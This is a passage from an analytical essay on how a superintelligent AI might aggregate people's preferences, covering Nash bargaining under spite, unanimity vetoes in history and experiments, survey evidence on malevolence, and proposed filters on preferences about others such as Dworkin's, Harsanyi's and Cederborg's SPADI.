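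The result also holds under rules other than Nash's. If a coin flip decides whether Bob or Dave chooses among the Pareto improvements, Bob gives Dave nothing, and Dave takes the most that Bob will tolerate. When *w* is 4, Dave gets either 0 or 20, so he averages 10, the same as under Nash's solution. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) mentions the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as an alternative that economists introduced after criticism of Nash's conditions. This solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get from any acceptable deal, and in this example it also gives Dave 10.

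Kindness has the opposite effect. If Bob gains half a point for each unit Dave gets, *w* is −0.5, and the formula gives Dave all 100 units. Bob's score is again 50, so he has no complaint, but a world run this way would move resources from people who wish others well to people who resent others.

A world without superintelligence is still a much better disagreement point for Dave than an unrestricted draw. Suppose *w* is 1 and Bob gains a point for each point of harm he does to Dave. A coin toss decides who controls the AI. If Bob wins, he keeps all 100 units and hurts Dave as much as he can. If Dave wins, he takes the 100 units and leaves Bob alone.

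| If they don't agree | Dave's expected score without a deal | Dave's score under Nash |
|---|---|---|
| There is no superintelligence | 0 | 25 |
| They toss a coin, and Bob could do 100 points of harm | 0 | 12.5 |
| They toss a coin, and Bob could do 300 points of harm | −100 | −75 |

In the last row, Bob expects a score of 150 from the toss. Even with all 100 units he would reach only 100, so he will reject any deal that leaves Dave unhurt. Both men prefer the toss to be replaced by a deal in which the AI does 75 points of harm to Dave, because Dave then gets −75 instead of −100 and Bob gets 175 instead of 150. This deal is a small-scale version of Cederborg's lesser punishment. Davidad's restriction rules it out and raises Dave's score from −75 to 25, but Dave would have had 50 if Bob hadn't resented him.

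A refusal can also cause waste. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* considers people who turn out to want different things from the same bundle of goods. In the extreme case, where each wants only what the other doesn't, Nash's solution changes from giving each person half the goods to giving each everything they want, which doubles both payoffs. Suppose there are 100 units that only Dave can use and another 100 that only Bob can use. If *w* is 0, each gets all of his own goods. If *w* is 4, Bob's score is 100 − 4*D*, where *D* is the number of units Dave gets, and Nash's solution gives Dave 12.5 units. The other 87.5 units that only Dave can use go unused because Bob doesn't want him to have them.

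### Who can afford to say no

People who badly need an agreement do worse in a negotiation, even when nobody is hostile. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, two players each choose how tough to be, and more toughness raises the risk that the talks break down. The player who is more averse to risk ends up with a smaller share, and a player with more to lose from a breakdown has less reason to be tough. Nash's solution has a similar effect. If Dave is poor, his first few units matter much more to him than later ones, so his utility could be modeled as the square root of his units. Nash's solution then gives him about 33 units and Bob 67, even though Bob isn't hostile to him.

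An extremist may have little to lose if negotiations fail. If Bob thinks a rich world full of unpunished heretics is hardly better than no superintelligence, he can hold out more easily than Dave, who hopes for a cure for his cancer. Dave is also under pressure to concede if the disagreement point, a world without superintelligence, would be poor and dangerous.

An altruist is in a particularly weak position, because a breakdown in negotiations hurts everyone she cares about. In Cederborg's example, only two people have to agree, an altruist and a man who wants to punish the half of humanity he regards as heretics. The altruist judges each plan by how well people do on average, so the worse things would be without an agreement, the more cruelty the man can demand. Suppose everyone would be at 0 without superintelligence, and an agreement would raise the non-heretics to 100. She would prefer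 any plan that left the heretics above −100 to no agreement. If everyone would instead be at −50 without superintelligence, she would accept plans that left the heretics as low as −200, since the average of 100 and −200 is −50.

The heretics could stop this if their consent were required, but then other fanatics would also have a veto, which might leave no admissible plan. Cederborg would instead limit which preferences about other people count, so the punisher couldn't use his wish to hurt heretics as a bargaining chip.

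### Pretending to mind

The example so far assumes that everyone knows what Bob wants. If he doesn't mind Dave's gains at all but convinces everyone that his *w* is 4, he gets 90 units instead of 50, and he enjoys all of them. He has to lie about how much he minds Dave's gains. Multiplying all his scores by ten wouldn't help, since Nash's solution ignores their scale.

Dave can tell the same lie. If each man claims to lose four points for every unit the other gets, no division appears to leave both better off, so they end up with nothing, although neither actually minds what the other has.

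In theory, people can't gain by lying about their preferences under CEV, because the AI works out what they want instead of asking them. But Davidad's plan depends on specifications that stakeholders provide. A government that claimed to be harmed by its rival's prosperity could get a larger share of the gains, and nobody could easily prove that it was lying.

Large groups have the same trouble even when nobody mentions hatred. Suppose a developer who expects to make $1 million from a site needs to buy ten plots from ten owners. Each owner knows that the project can't go ahead without his plot, so he might ask for $200,000 above its value. If all ten do, they want $2 million in total and the project fails, even though a premium of $50,000 each would have made everyone involved better off.

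According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely will always reach the efficient outcome. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much a yes would be worth to them. They proved that if these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

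To see why size matters, suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1 to each person, and only that person knows which. Those who say they gain will jointly pay 1 to each person who says he loses. The plan goes ahead if the reported gains exceed the reported losses.

With two people, someone who gains from the plan does better on average by admitting it. The plan is then certain to go ahead. He keeps 3 if the other person also gains, because no one needs compensation, and 2 if the other person loses, because he pays 1 in compensation. The two cases are equally likely, so he averages 2.5. If he pretends to lose, he gets 4 when the other person gains, but when the other person loses, the plan is rejected and he gets nothing, so he averages 2.

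With 1,000 people, one false claim almost never blocks the plan. Someone who gains and admits it pays about 1 and keeps about 2, while someone who gains but pretends to lose ends up with 4. Everyone therefore claims to lose, and no one is left to pay the compensation.

A cleverer system of payments doesn't help. Since one person's claim hardly affects the decision, people will be honest only if those who admit to gaining are paid almost as much as those who claim to lose. The people who really lose each need 1 in compensation, so everyone has to receive about 1, and no one is left to fund the payments. If the group could impose the plan without anyone's consent, the average person would gain 1, but about half of the people would lose 1 each, which the Pareto rule forbids.

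The difficulty disappears if everyone is sure to gain at least a little, because then nobody needs compensation or can credibly claim to have lost. This is an argument for Drexler's hope that very large gains would make agreement easier, since a person who becomes a thousand times richer can't plausibly say he is poorer.

A person can claim to be worse off because he minds what the heretics have. As long as some people, like Bob, really do mind, others can imitate them, and checking their health or bank accounts won't expose the lie. Compensating everyone who claims this could use up all the gains, while compensating no one would break the promise to the people who really are worse off in their own view. An AI that accurately worked out everyone's preferences could refuse the imitators, but it would still have to satisfy the people who really have these preferences. A group that expected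 this would have a reason to raise its children to hate its rivals.

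## Evidence from unanimous bodies, bargaining experiments and studies of spite

The arguments about blocking and bargaining power assume that people who can stop an agreement will do so or demand something in return for their consent. They also assume that some people want others to suffer and would go on wanting it however much they learned. There is plenty of evidence for the first assumption from parliaments, treaties and laboratory experiments. For the second, there is good evidence that mild spite is widespread, but almost none of the lasting, absolute hostility that Cederborg describes.

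### Parliaments and treaties that need everyone

From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, by objecting. This right is called the liberum veto. Deputies had long been expected to agree, but they had usually persuaded or ignored a lone objector. In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, objected to prolonging the session, and the speaker treated his objection as binding. Because the Sejm passed all the laws of a session as one package, one objection also cancelled everything already agreed. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

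Many of the objectors acted for a powerful nobleman or a foreign ambassador. Anyone who wanted a session to fail needed to win over only one deputy, and in 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the veto because it helped keep Poland weak. A veto over the long-term future would carry the same risk, since people who preferred the baseline could bribe or frighten someone into using it for them.

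Historians disagree about how much harm the veto did. Władysław Konopczyński, who wrote a history of it, blamed it for much of the state's paralysis. Others see it as a symptom of the power of great landowners and neighbouring armies. The nobles could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a league whose sessions decided by majority vote. A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in 1791, but this did not prevent a Russian invasion the next year. *The Unanimity Rule and Religious Fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (2008), by the economist Dalibor Roháč, defends the early practice with Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning. In this account, unanimity protected Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox nobles from one another, but it became less useful as more nobles became Catholic.

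A modern example is the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which regulates fishing around Antarctica. Any of its 27 members can block a decision. In 2016 they created a protected area of about 1.55 million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, but only after years of concessions by the sponsors, who had once asked for about 2.3 million. The sponsors also opened some zones to limited fishing for research and accepted that the protection would lapse after 35 years unless every member agreed to renew it. The members have created no protected area since. Proposals for East Antarctica, the Weddell Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula have failed year after year, mostly because Russia and China objected.

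CCAMLR's consensus rule can also let an existing protection lapse. Its members had divided the catch limit for krill, a small crustacean, among several zones so that boats wouldn't take the whole catch from the waters where penguins and whales feed. That measure had an expiry date, and in 2024 the members couldn't agree to renew it. The next season, the fleet reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes by August 2025 and had to stop early for the first time. The annual meeting in October 2025 ended without agreement on krill zones or new protected areas. Without an expiry date, the measure would have stayed in force until every member agreed to repeal it.

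Governments did better with the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that damage it. Joining was voluntary, and members have in practice decided by consensus, although the treaty allows majority votes on some matters. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and received help from a fund that richer countries paid into. This fits well with Wicksell's argument that a worthwhile project can win everyone's consent if the costs are divided properly. But the treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that joined to keep its imports might have preferred a world without the treaty, so universal membership doesn't prove that everyone gained.

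None of these cases required anyone to give up a wish to see others suffer. The Antarctic objectors wanted fish or influence, and no government wanted the ozone layer destroyed for its own sake. The cases show how much harm vetoes can do even without hatred.

### Dividing money in the laboratory

When a parliament or the parties to a treaty deadlock, it is hard to tell whether the voting rule was the cause or the members disagreed too much. Experimenters can separate these causes by giving similar groups the same problem and changing only the rule. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) reports an experiment that compared majority rule with unanimity in groups that had to divide a sum of money, where failing to agree was costly.

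Experiments of this kind usually follow a model by the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn. A lottery picks one member to propose a division, and the group votes on it. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the lottery picks again. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are dividing $100, and each failure shrinks the sum by a tenth. Before the next draw all three are in the same position, so each can expect $30, a third of the remaining $90. Anyone who cares only about money therefore has no reason to refuse $30 now. If Ana makes the first proposal, she will offer $30 to each person whose vote she needs.

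| Rule | Ana, who proposes | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | $70 | $30 | $0 |
| Unanimity | $40 | $30 | $30 |

The veto protects Cal, leaves Ana worse off and doesn't affect Ben. The model also predicts agreement in the first round under both rules, because everyone can work out what the others will accept.

In Miller and Vanberg's laboratory experiments, each person was more likely to reject an offer under unanimity rule than under majority rule. Unanimity also required more people to say yes, and the groups lost more money through delay. If two people each independently accept a proposal with a probability of 90 per cent, both will accept it 81 per cent of the time. If having a veto lowers each probability to 80 per cent, both will accept it only 64 per cent of the time.

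Caution may explain part of the extra stubbornness under unanimity. Under majority rule, someone who turns down an offer may be left out of the next one and get nothing. Suppose Ben values money by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to him, and expects the next round to follow the pattern in the table. With the same preferences in both cases, he would accept about $19 today under majority rule but hold out for about $30 under unanimity, because no deal can then pass without him.

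Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority rule and unanimity. Unanimity was slower than majority rule in small and large groups alike. They had expected this difference to be greater in the larger groups, but it wasn't. That somewhat weakens the objection that a veto becomes less workable as groups grow, though even the larger laboratory groups were tiny compared with a country.

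Holding out can pay even when it wastes money. Suppose Ana proposes $45 for herself, $30 for Ben and $25 for Cal. If Cal refuses and the three then split the remaining $90 equally, he gains $5, Ben breaks even and Ana loses $15. But Cal loses too if the next offer is no better.

People who would lose less if talks broke down have a more reliable advantage. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, studied groups whose members would receive different amounts if talks collapsed. In their model, a member who would receive more from a collapse always does better under unanimity, but can do worse under majority rule because the others prefer partners who will accept less. Their experiments with three players broadly agreed with the model. This supports the earlier worry that an extremist who barely minds losing the gains from superintelligence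 could demand a large share of them, but only where his consent is required.

Unanimity does better when waiting would increase the amount to share. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* distinguishes two mistakes a group can make: settling when it should wait, and waiting when it has nothing to gain. According to the theoretical work the paper discusses, majority rule is prone to settling too early.

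Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal can divide $30 today or $42 tomorrow, and tomorrow each would get $14 on average. Under majority rule, Ana can offer Ben $14 today and keep $16. Ben accepts, Cal gets nothing, and the group loses the extra $12. Under unanimity, Ana would have to pay Ben and Cal $14 each and keep only $2, so she prefers to wait. A majority that can permanently claim the resources of space might make the same mistake by settling before anyone knows how much there is to share. But a veto also lets a person who gains nothing from waiting delay a good decision.

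### Paying to make other people poorer

In the bargaining experiments, a person who rejects an offer usually hopes for a better one. Experimenters have also let people destroy each other's money, to see whether they will hurt others without that hope.

The best-known study is Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Players won money by betting, and some also received extra money they had not earned. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price that varied between groups from 2 to 25 cents per dollar. Almost two-thirds did so, and they destroyed more of the richer players' money.

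These prices give a minimum for the weight *w* from the earlier bargaining examples, the number of points Bob loses for each unit that Dave gets. Someone who pays 25 cents to destroy a dollar has a *w* of at least 0.25. If his *w* is exactly 0.25, he will accept any deal in which the other person gains up to four times as much as he does. Two such people are far from a deadlock like Gregg and Jeff's, because their weights multiply to about 0.06, and a deadlock requires more than 1. The result therefore shows that mild resentment is common, but not that it would prevent a Pareto improvement. Some players may have had much higher weights, but the experiment couldn't detect them because it never charged more than 25 cents per dollar.

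Many people are less spiteful when others can see what they do. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) let pairs of players destroy each other's earnings for no material gain. Players did so in fewer than one decision in ten when their partner could tell who was to blame, but in almost 40 per cent of decisions when chance might also have destroyed the money. An AI that worked out everyone's private wishes would presumably find this hidden spite, and would have to decide whether the shame that usually restrains people is part of what they want.

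Some of this behaviour may be play rather than spite. Laboratory participants who have only one interesting option may choose it to see what happens, or because they assume they are supposed to. Even so, *Social transmission of spite and altruism* (2024) describes spite as surprisingly common in humans and rare in other animals.

Other studies look at cruelty that people enjoy. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked volunteers to choose among unpleasant jobs, including dropping live bugs into what appeared to be a grinder. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs, though the machine secretly left them unharmed. In a second experiment, volunteers could blast noise at an opponent who never retaliated. Some who scored high on sadism were willing to do a boring task first for the chance to blast the opponent. Medical Xpress (2013) quotes Buckels as saying that such people "aren't necessarily serial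 killers or sexual deviants".

The essay *What is malevolence?*, which reviews research on traits such as sadism and psychopathy, describes experiments suggesting that sadistic people want the victim to really suffer, and that a convincing appearance of suffering is not enough. This bears on Randall's idea of letting fanatics watch simulated heretics burn. If the finding is right, an AI could satisfy sadistic people with a simulation only by deceiving them.

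Hostility may weaken with social distance. In a recent experiment with imaginary money, more than half of the participants gave up some of their own reward at least once so that a person they disliked would lose. They generally did so less often when that person was more socially distant. Most people are strangers to one another, so personal dislike may produce fewer vetoes than these rates suggest. A religious duty to punish heretics is different because it covers people the believer has never met.

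### Where the survey figures come from

Late in his exchange with Cederborg, Randall quoted two figures. More than 16 per cent of people say they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and more than 20 per cent would take a punch so that someone they dislike gets two.

Both figures come from *What is malevolence?*, which calculates them from public data on a 16-question personality test taken by more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. The data accompany *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2024), which is about why people who put their own interests far above others' tend to vote for the right. That paper did not study whether anyone would accept eternal punishment to harm an enemy.

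| What people agreed to | Strongly agree | Agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make some people suffer, even at the price of hell | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Take a punch so that someone disliked gets two | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |

These percentages haven't been adjusted to match each country's population. The essay acknowledges that perhaps 4 per cent of respondents weren't sincere and that others may not have taken the statements literally. It also suggests that people are more likely to hide a cruel wish than to invent one, so the true figures could be higher.

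It is hard to tell what people meant by agreeing with the first statement. Someone who doesn't believe in hell can agree without expecting anyone to suffer there. "Some people" could mean the followers of a neighbour's religion or the man who murdered the respondent's sister. A person may also agree while angry at a former boss and feel differently a few days later. None of this makes the answer harmless, but Cederborg's Bob has to go further than agreeing with a statement, because he must refuse every possible benefit to punish a man who has done nothing to him.

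The second statement is easier to put into numbers. If each punch takes one point from the person who receives it, someone who would take one so that an enemy gets two has a *w* of at least 0.5 towards that enemy. In the earlier example, where two men divided 100 units under Nash's bargaining solution, a *w* of exactly 0.5 reduces Dave's share from 50 units to about 33, a serious loss that still leaves him with something. Even two people who feel this way about each other can find deals that benefit both.

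Answers to such questions predict behaviour to some extent. When 113 people in Britain played a money-destroying game and then answered a questionnaire about spite, their questionnaire scores predicted whether they had spent money on destruction, and how much. But the game involved small sums, and the questionnaire measured a general tendency, so neither shows that anyone has an unconditional wish to hurt a particular group.

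Different questions produce different rates. According to *What is malevolence?*, about 12 per cent of respondents in a large German survey in 2021 agreed that they take revenge after a serious wrong. Only about 3 per cent of people who take an online personality test score as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement.

A more recent survey of over 1,000 people comes closer to Bob's view. It asked whether respondents would, if they could, create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. Between 10 and 14 per cent of American respondents and 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements. These figures exclude many careless answers, although some may remain. Most people in China are not religious, so the wish for endless punishment doesn't seem to depend on believing in a god who demands it. That counts against Randall's suggestion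 that such wishes would fade once everyone knew the truth about the universe.

### Whether hostility survives reflection

No study has measured extrapolated preferences, and none could, because nobody can give people all the relevant facts and unlimited time to think. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

Some people dislike their own cruelty. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which people with strong dark traits judged those traits less harshly than other people did, but still rated them below the midpoint of a likeability scale. Someone who is ashamed of enjoying a rival's pain might stop wanting it on reflection. In a small trial with boys in detention, a compassion-based treatment reduced psychopathic traits more than the usual treatment did. People also became less generous to an anonymous partner after seeing examples of spiteful behaviour in the online experiment in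 *Social transmission of spite and altruism*. A preference that changes this easily may not be a settled part of a person's values.

Other people approve of their own hostility. Some philosophers who have thought carefully about punishment for a long time believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering deters nobody. They need not be cruel by temperament, and most would limit the punishment to what the crime deserved. Bob is more like them than like the volunteers who chose to kill bugs, so tests for sadism could miss him. *What is malevolence?* points out that cruel people can have sincere moral convictions, and it leaves open whether powerful people would endorse their malevolent wishes after reflection.

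Work on ideological fanaticism and the long-term future makes a stronger case for optimism. It describes fanatics as people who divide the world into good and evil, treat opponents as less than human and refuse to revise their beliefs. If a fanatic stays hostile because he refuses to listen, an extrapolation procedure that makes him consider every argument might change his mind. But if he regards steadfastness as a virtue, Cederborg's complaint about rewriting Bob's moral outlook also applies to him.

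Time alone doesn't settle the matter either. In 1965 and 1966, soldiers and militias in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people whom they accused of communism. In Joshua Oppenheimer's documentary *The Act of Killing* (2012), some of the killers cheerfully act out their murders more than forty years later. One of them, Anwar Congo, eventually retches on the roof where he strangled people. After decades in which they could have reflected, several of these men were proud and at least one was sick, but they had spent those years in a country that treated them as heroes.

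### Larger stakes and larger numbers

The laboratory evidence comes from small groups and modest sums, but there is some reason to think that people become less stubborn as the stakes rise. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, both get nothing. People often reject a small share out of anger at the unfairness. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As the sum grew, people became less likely to reject the same percentage of it, and at the largest sums they rejected hardly any offers. This supports Drexler's hope that abundance makes agreement easier, at least for people who would drop their objection in return for a large enough gain.

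Offering people money to drop an objection can strengthen it. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something such as land or the right of return. Among those who considered the issue sacred, adding money increased anger and support for violence. But opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred, even with no material benefit. So people who refuse money may still accept a different kind of concession. Cederborg's Bob would accept neither, and the study doesn't establish whether anyone like him exists.

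Surveys of ordinary size can't establish it either. Suppose researchers gave a perfect test for absolute refusal to a random sample of 37,000 people and found nobody who qualified. They could be 95 per cent confident that such people made up no more than about one in 12,000 of the population, which would still allow for as many as 650,000 of them worldwide. Cederborg's argument requires only two such people with conflicting demands. If extremists accept compensation, a handful of them has less effect on the negotiation. The milder, more common hostility that researchers can measure then matters more.

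## Which preferences about other people should count

Someone who resents other people's gains can block every change or demand a lot in return for agreeing to one. The obvious remedy is to stop counting such preferences, but deciding which ones to drop is harder, because a wish that a neighbour suffer and a wish that he recover are both preferences about others. Such preferences can cause trouble even without hatred, as when two people disagree about which of them should read a novel.

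### One book and two readers

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) considered a society that leaves some private matters to each person. For example, Sen thought a person should be free to sleep on his back or belly, even if most people are "nosey enough" to mind.

Sen proved that no rule can meet two modest conditions and still find a best option for every possible set of preferences. The first condition is that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. The second, called weak Pareto, is that society prefers x to y whenever everyone does.

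He illustrated this with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains the odd middle of the table. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, which he thinks would be more dangerous. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

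Each man's choice between reading the book himself and leaving it unread is his own business. Prude would leave it unread, so society ranks "no one" above "Prude", and Lewd would read it, so society ranks "Lewd" above "no one". Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) points out that a planner who stopped there would give the book to Lewd, although both men would rather Prude had it. Adding that shared preference produces the cycle Econlib describes, in which "no one" beats "Prude", "Prude" beats "Lewd" and "Lewd" beats "no one". Whatever society chooses, it either overrides a private decision or picks something that both men like less than an available alternative.

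A rule that allows only Pareto improvements on a baseline avoids the circle, but its result depends on who has the book at the start. That dependence disappears if we ignore each man's views about the other's reading, because the only preferences left are Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it.

| Baseline | Result if all preferences count | Result if only a man's own reading counts |
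|---|---|---|
| No one reads it | No one reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Prude reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

In the last column, the man who wants to read the book reads it and the man who doesn't want to doesn't have to, which looks like the liberal answer. But Prude regards the change in the first row as a loss, and both men regard the change in the second row as a loss, because they both preferred Prude to have the book.

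### Rights that people can trade away

Gibbard proposed a solution in 1974. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* summarises it as giving people alienable rights over the options assigned to them. A person gives up a right if, were he to use it, other people's rights or everyone's agreement would lead to an option he likes no better than the one he was trying to avoid.

If Prude insisted that no one read the book, Lewd would use his own right and read it, which is what Prude wants least. Prude therefore gives up his right and reads the book himself. Lewd has no reason to give up his right, because if he claims the book, both men will agree to pass it to Prude, which is Lewd's favourite outcome. Society now ranks "Prude" first, "Lewd" second and "no one" last, so the ranking is no longer circular.

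Prude's nosiness leads him to give up some of his own freedom but does not reduce Lewd's. Someone who didn't care what others read would never have to make this trade. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, also favours rights that people can give up, and argues that such rights reconcile liberal principles with the Pareto principle.

Another reply treats a right as the freedom to act instead of the power to settle society's ranking. Suzumura traces it to an observation by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose each man has his own copy of the book. Lewd will read his whatever Prude does, and Prude will leave his closed whatever Lewd does. But both would prefer that Prude read and Lewd not, so respecting their freedom still leads to a result they both like less. To get the result they prefer, they would need a contract, and someone would have to check that Prude was really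 reading.

Trading works less well for a heretic who faces a fanatic, because the heretic may give up his right not to be punished to avoid something worse, as the heretics' delegates do in PCEV. A tradeable right therefore protects people only if they start from a position where nobody can threaten them.

### Ignoring what a fanatic wants

Suppose Gregg, one of the religious fanatics in Cederborg's example, lives near a heretic named Steve who has cancer. A superintelligence could cure Steve and give Gregg a better house. Gregg thinks no house can make up for the cure, so the plan isn't a Pareto improvement if all his preferences count.

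The political theorist Robert Goodin calls the remedy "laundering preferences". Whoever combines people's preferences leaves out certain classes of them, so Gregg keeps his wish but it doesn't affect the result. Goodin argues that a decision to combine preferences already limits which of them can count. The procedure gives Gregg a say because his wants matter, so he can't use that say to demand that Steve's wants count against Steve. This is a reason to filter preferences, but it doesn't determine which ones to leave out.

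The economist John Harsanyi would exclude antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Chang explains that Harsanyi based utilitarian ethics on goodwill towards everyone. No amount of goodwill towards Gregg can oblige people to help him hurt Steve out of malice. Harsanyi would keep Gregg in the moral community but exclude the hostile part of his personality.

Gregg may reply that he bears Steve no malice and only wants justice. Harsanyi would exclude this preference too, because he counted only personal preferences, not moral ones. He also corrected preferences for factual errors and careless reasoning, much as extrapolation does, so the exclusion matters only for hostility that survives the correction. But motives are hard to identify. Cal, who lost a point in an earlier example because he disliked seeing Ana and Ben so rich, would lose his veto if he was merely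 envious but should keep it if he feared what rich neighbours could do to him.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin classified preferences by what they are about rather than by the motive behind them. A personal preference is for a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is for "the assignment of goods and opportunities to others". A white applicant may have a personal preference for a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances. He may also have an external preference for it because he despises black people. Dworkin would count only the personal preference.

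Gregg's wish is external whether it comes from hatred, duty or taste, so Dworkin would ignore it. He would also ignore the wish of Steve's sister that her brother be cured, though this doesn't matter here because Steve wants the cure himself.

Gregg could try to get round Dworkin's filter by saying the thought of a healthy heretic makes him feel ill. Feeling ill is his own experience, so his objection now sounds personal. Chang notes that Dworkin didn't define a "good", and that under a broad enough definition every external preference becomes personal. The filter works only if it excludes distress that depends on disapproving of other people. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a minority was present upset them. If that distress counted, a Pareto rule would let the majority keep out anyone who wanted to join the minority.

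Giving such preferences less weight isn't enough. In the earlier example where Bob and Dave divided 100 units, reducing Bob's resentment from 4 points per unit to 0.04 would raise Dave's share under Nash's solution from 10 units to about 48. But a change fails a Pareto test if it makes anyone even slightly worse off. If Gregg refuses all compensation, his objection would still block the cure at a hundredth of its weight.

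### Giving Steve a say over preferences about Steve

Cederborg would judge a preference about someone partly by whether that person accepts it. In one version of his proposal, a preference about Steve counts only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The sister's wish passes this test, but Gregg's meets neither condition.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg uses the name Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI) for the general feature of an AI that gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person it adopts. He considers this feature necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He argues that a clever AI will find ways to get what it wants for a person, so that person should care most about what the AI comes to want, and that once it wants to hurt them, it is too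 late to protect them.

Cederborg illustrates SPADI with a man called Dave who enjoys cracking his knuckles. Everyone else would like Dave to stop being the kind of person who enjoys this. The example assumes that an AI could change him with no side effects, that everyone feels equally strongly, and that nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, but one with the SPADI feature would leave him alone, so Cederborg concludes that no AI can both have this feature and always do what a group wants. He adds that what a group wants can be as bad for its members as what a man wants can be for his cells, since a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer may be happy for all his cells to die.

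A Pareto rule would protect Dave only if he cracked his knuckles in the baseline. Cederborg's rule would ignore other people's annoyance whatever the baseline, unless Dave approved of counting it.

The part of the rule about well-being can let in a preference to torture someone for his own good. Gregg might sincerely believe, as an inquisitor could, that a year of pain now will save Steve from an eternity of it. To exclude this preference, the rule must judge well-being by Steve's own standards or require Steve's approval every time. Steve's approval after extrapolation might differ from his approval now, so the designers would still have to decide which of the two counts.

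Randall suggested a narrower filter that would count a preference that Dave stop cracking his knuckles, but not a preference that he suffer. One version would remove the wish for suffering from the delegates who negotiate on people's behalf. The other would ignore it only when deciding which options are Pareto improvements.

Cederborg replied that a person can want terrible things to happen to a heretic without wanting him to suffer. His character George would like all heretics to undergo a certain treatment. George might even ask for whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret, a demand that doesn't mention any heretic's feelings. Randall's filter would let this through, although Steve might find the treatment as bad as anything Gregg had in mind. Cederborg doubts that anyone could list every reason people might have for wanting such things, so he prefers a rule that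 requires asking Steve.

Randall's two versions can lead to different bargains. Suppose Bob loses 4 points for each unit Dave gets, and the filter applies only to the test for Pareto improvements. Bob can then no longer block a plan that gives Dave all 100 units. But if they use Nash's solution and both start from zero, Bob's resentment still counts in the negotiation, and Dave still gets only 10 units. If a coin toss decides who picks the plan, Dave's average rises from 10 to 50 units, because he can now take everything when he wins. If the filter also removes Bob's resentment from the negotiation, Dave gets 50 units under either method.

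In a series of posts on boundaries that began in 2022, the researcher Andrew Critch proposed that people bargain from a default in which everyone's boundaries are respected. A boundary might enclose a person's body, mind or home. Punishing Steve would cross his boundary, while curing him wouldn't cross Gregg's, so Gregg can't have Steve punished by default, and no one has to examine Gregg's motives to decide this. Steve could still agree to do penance if Gregg offered him enough in return, much as Gibbard's rights allow.

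Boundaries protect Steve against threats but, like Davidad's baseline, they let Gregg refuse to share new resources. People also disagree about where boundaries lie. Smoke from a neighbour's fire crosses one, but it isn't obvious whether the sound of his prayers does, or who may speak for a child.

### Cases that don't involve cruelty

Most of these filters deal easily with Gregg's plain wish that Steve suffer. They give different results for other preferences.

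| Whose filter | George's treatment for heretics | The sister's wish that Steve recover | Bob's refusal of an AI that spares heretics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Ignored if malicious or moral | Counts | Ignored as a moral view |
| Dworkin | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Cederborg | Ignored unless the heretics approve | Counts | Depends on whom it is about |
| Randall | Counts | Counts | Counts |

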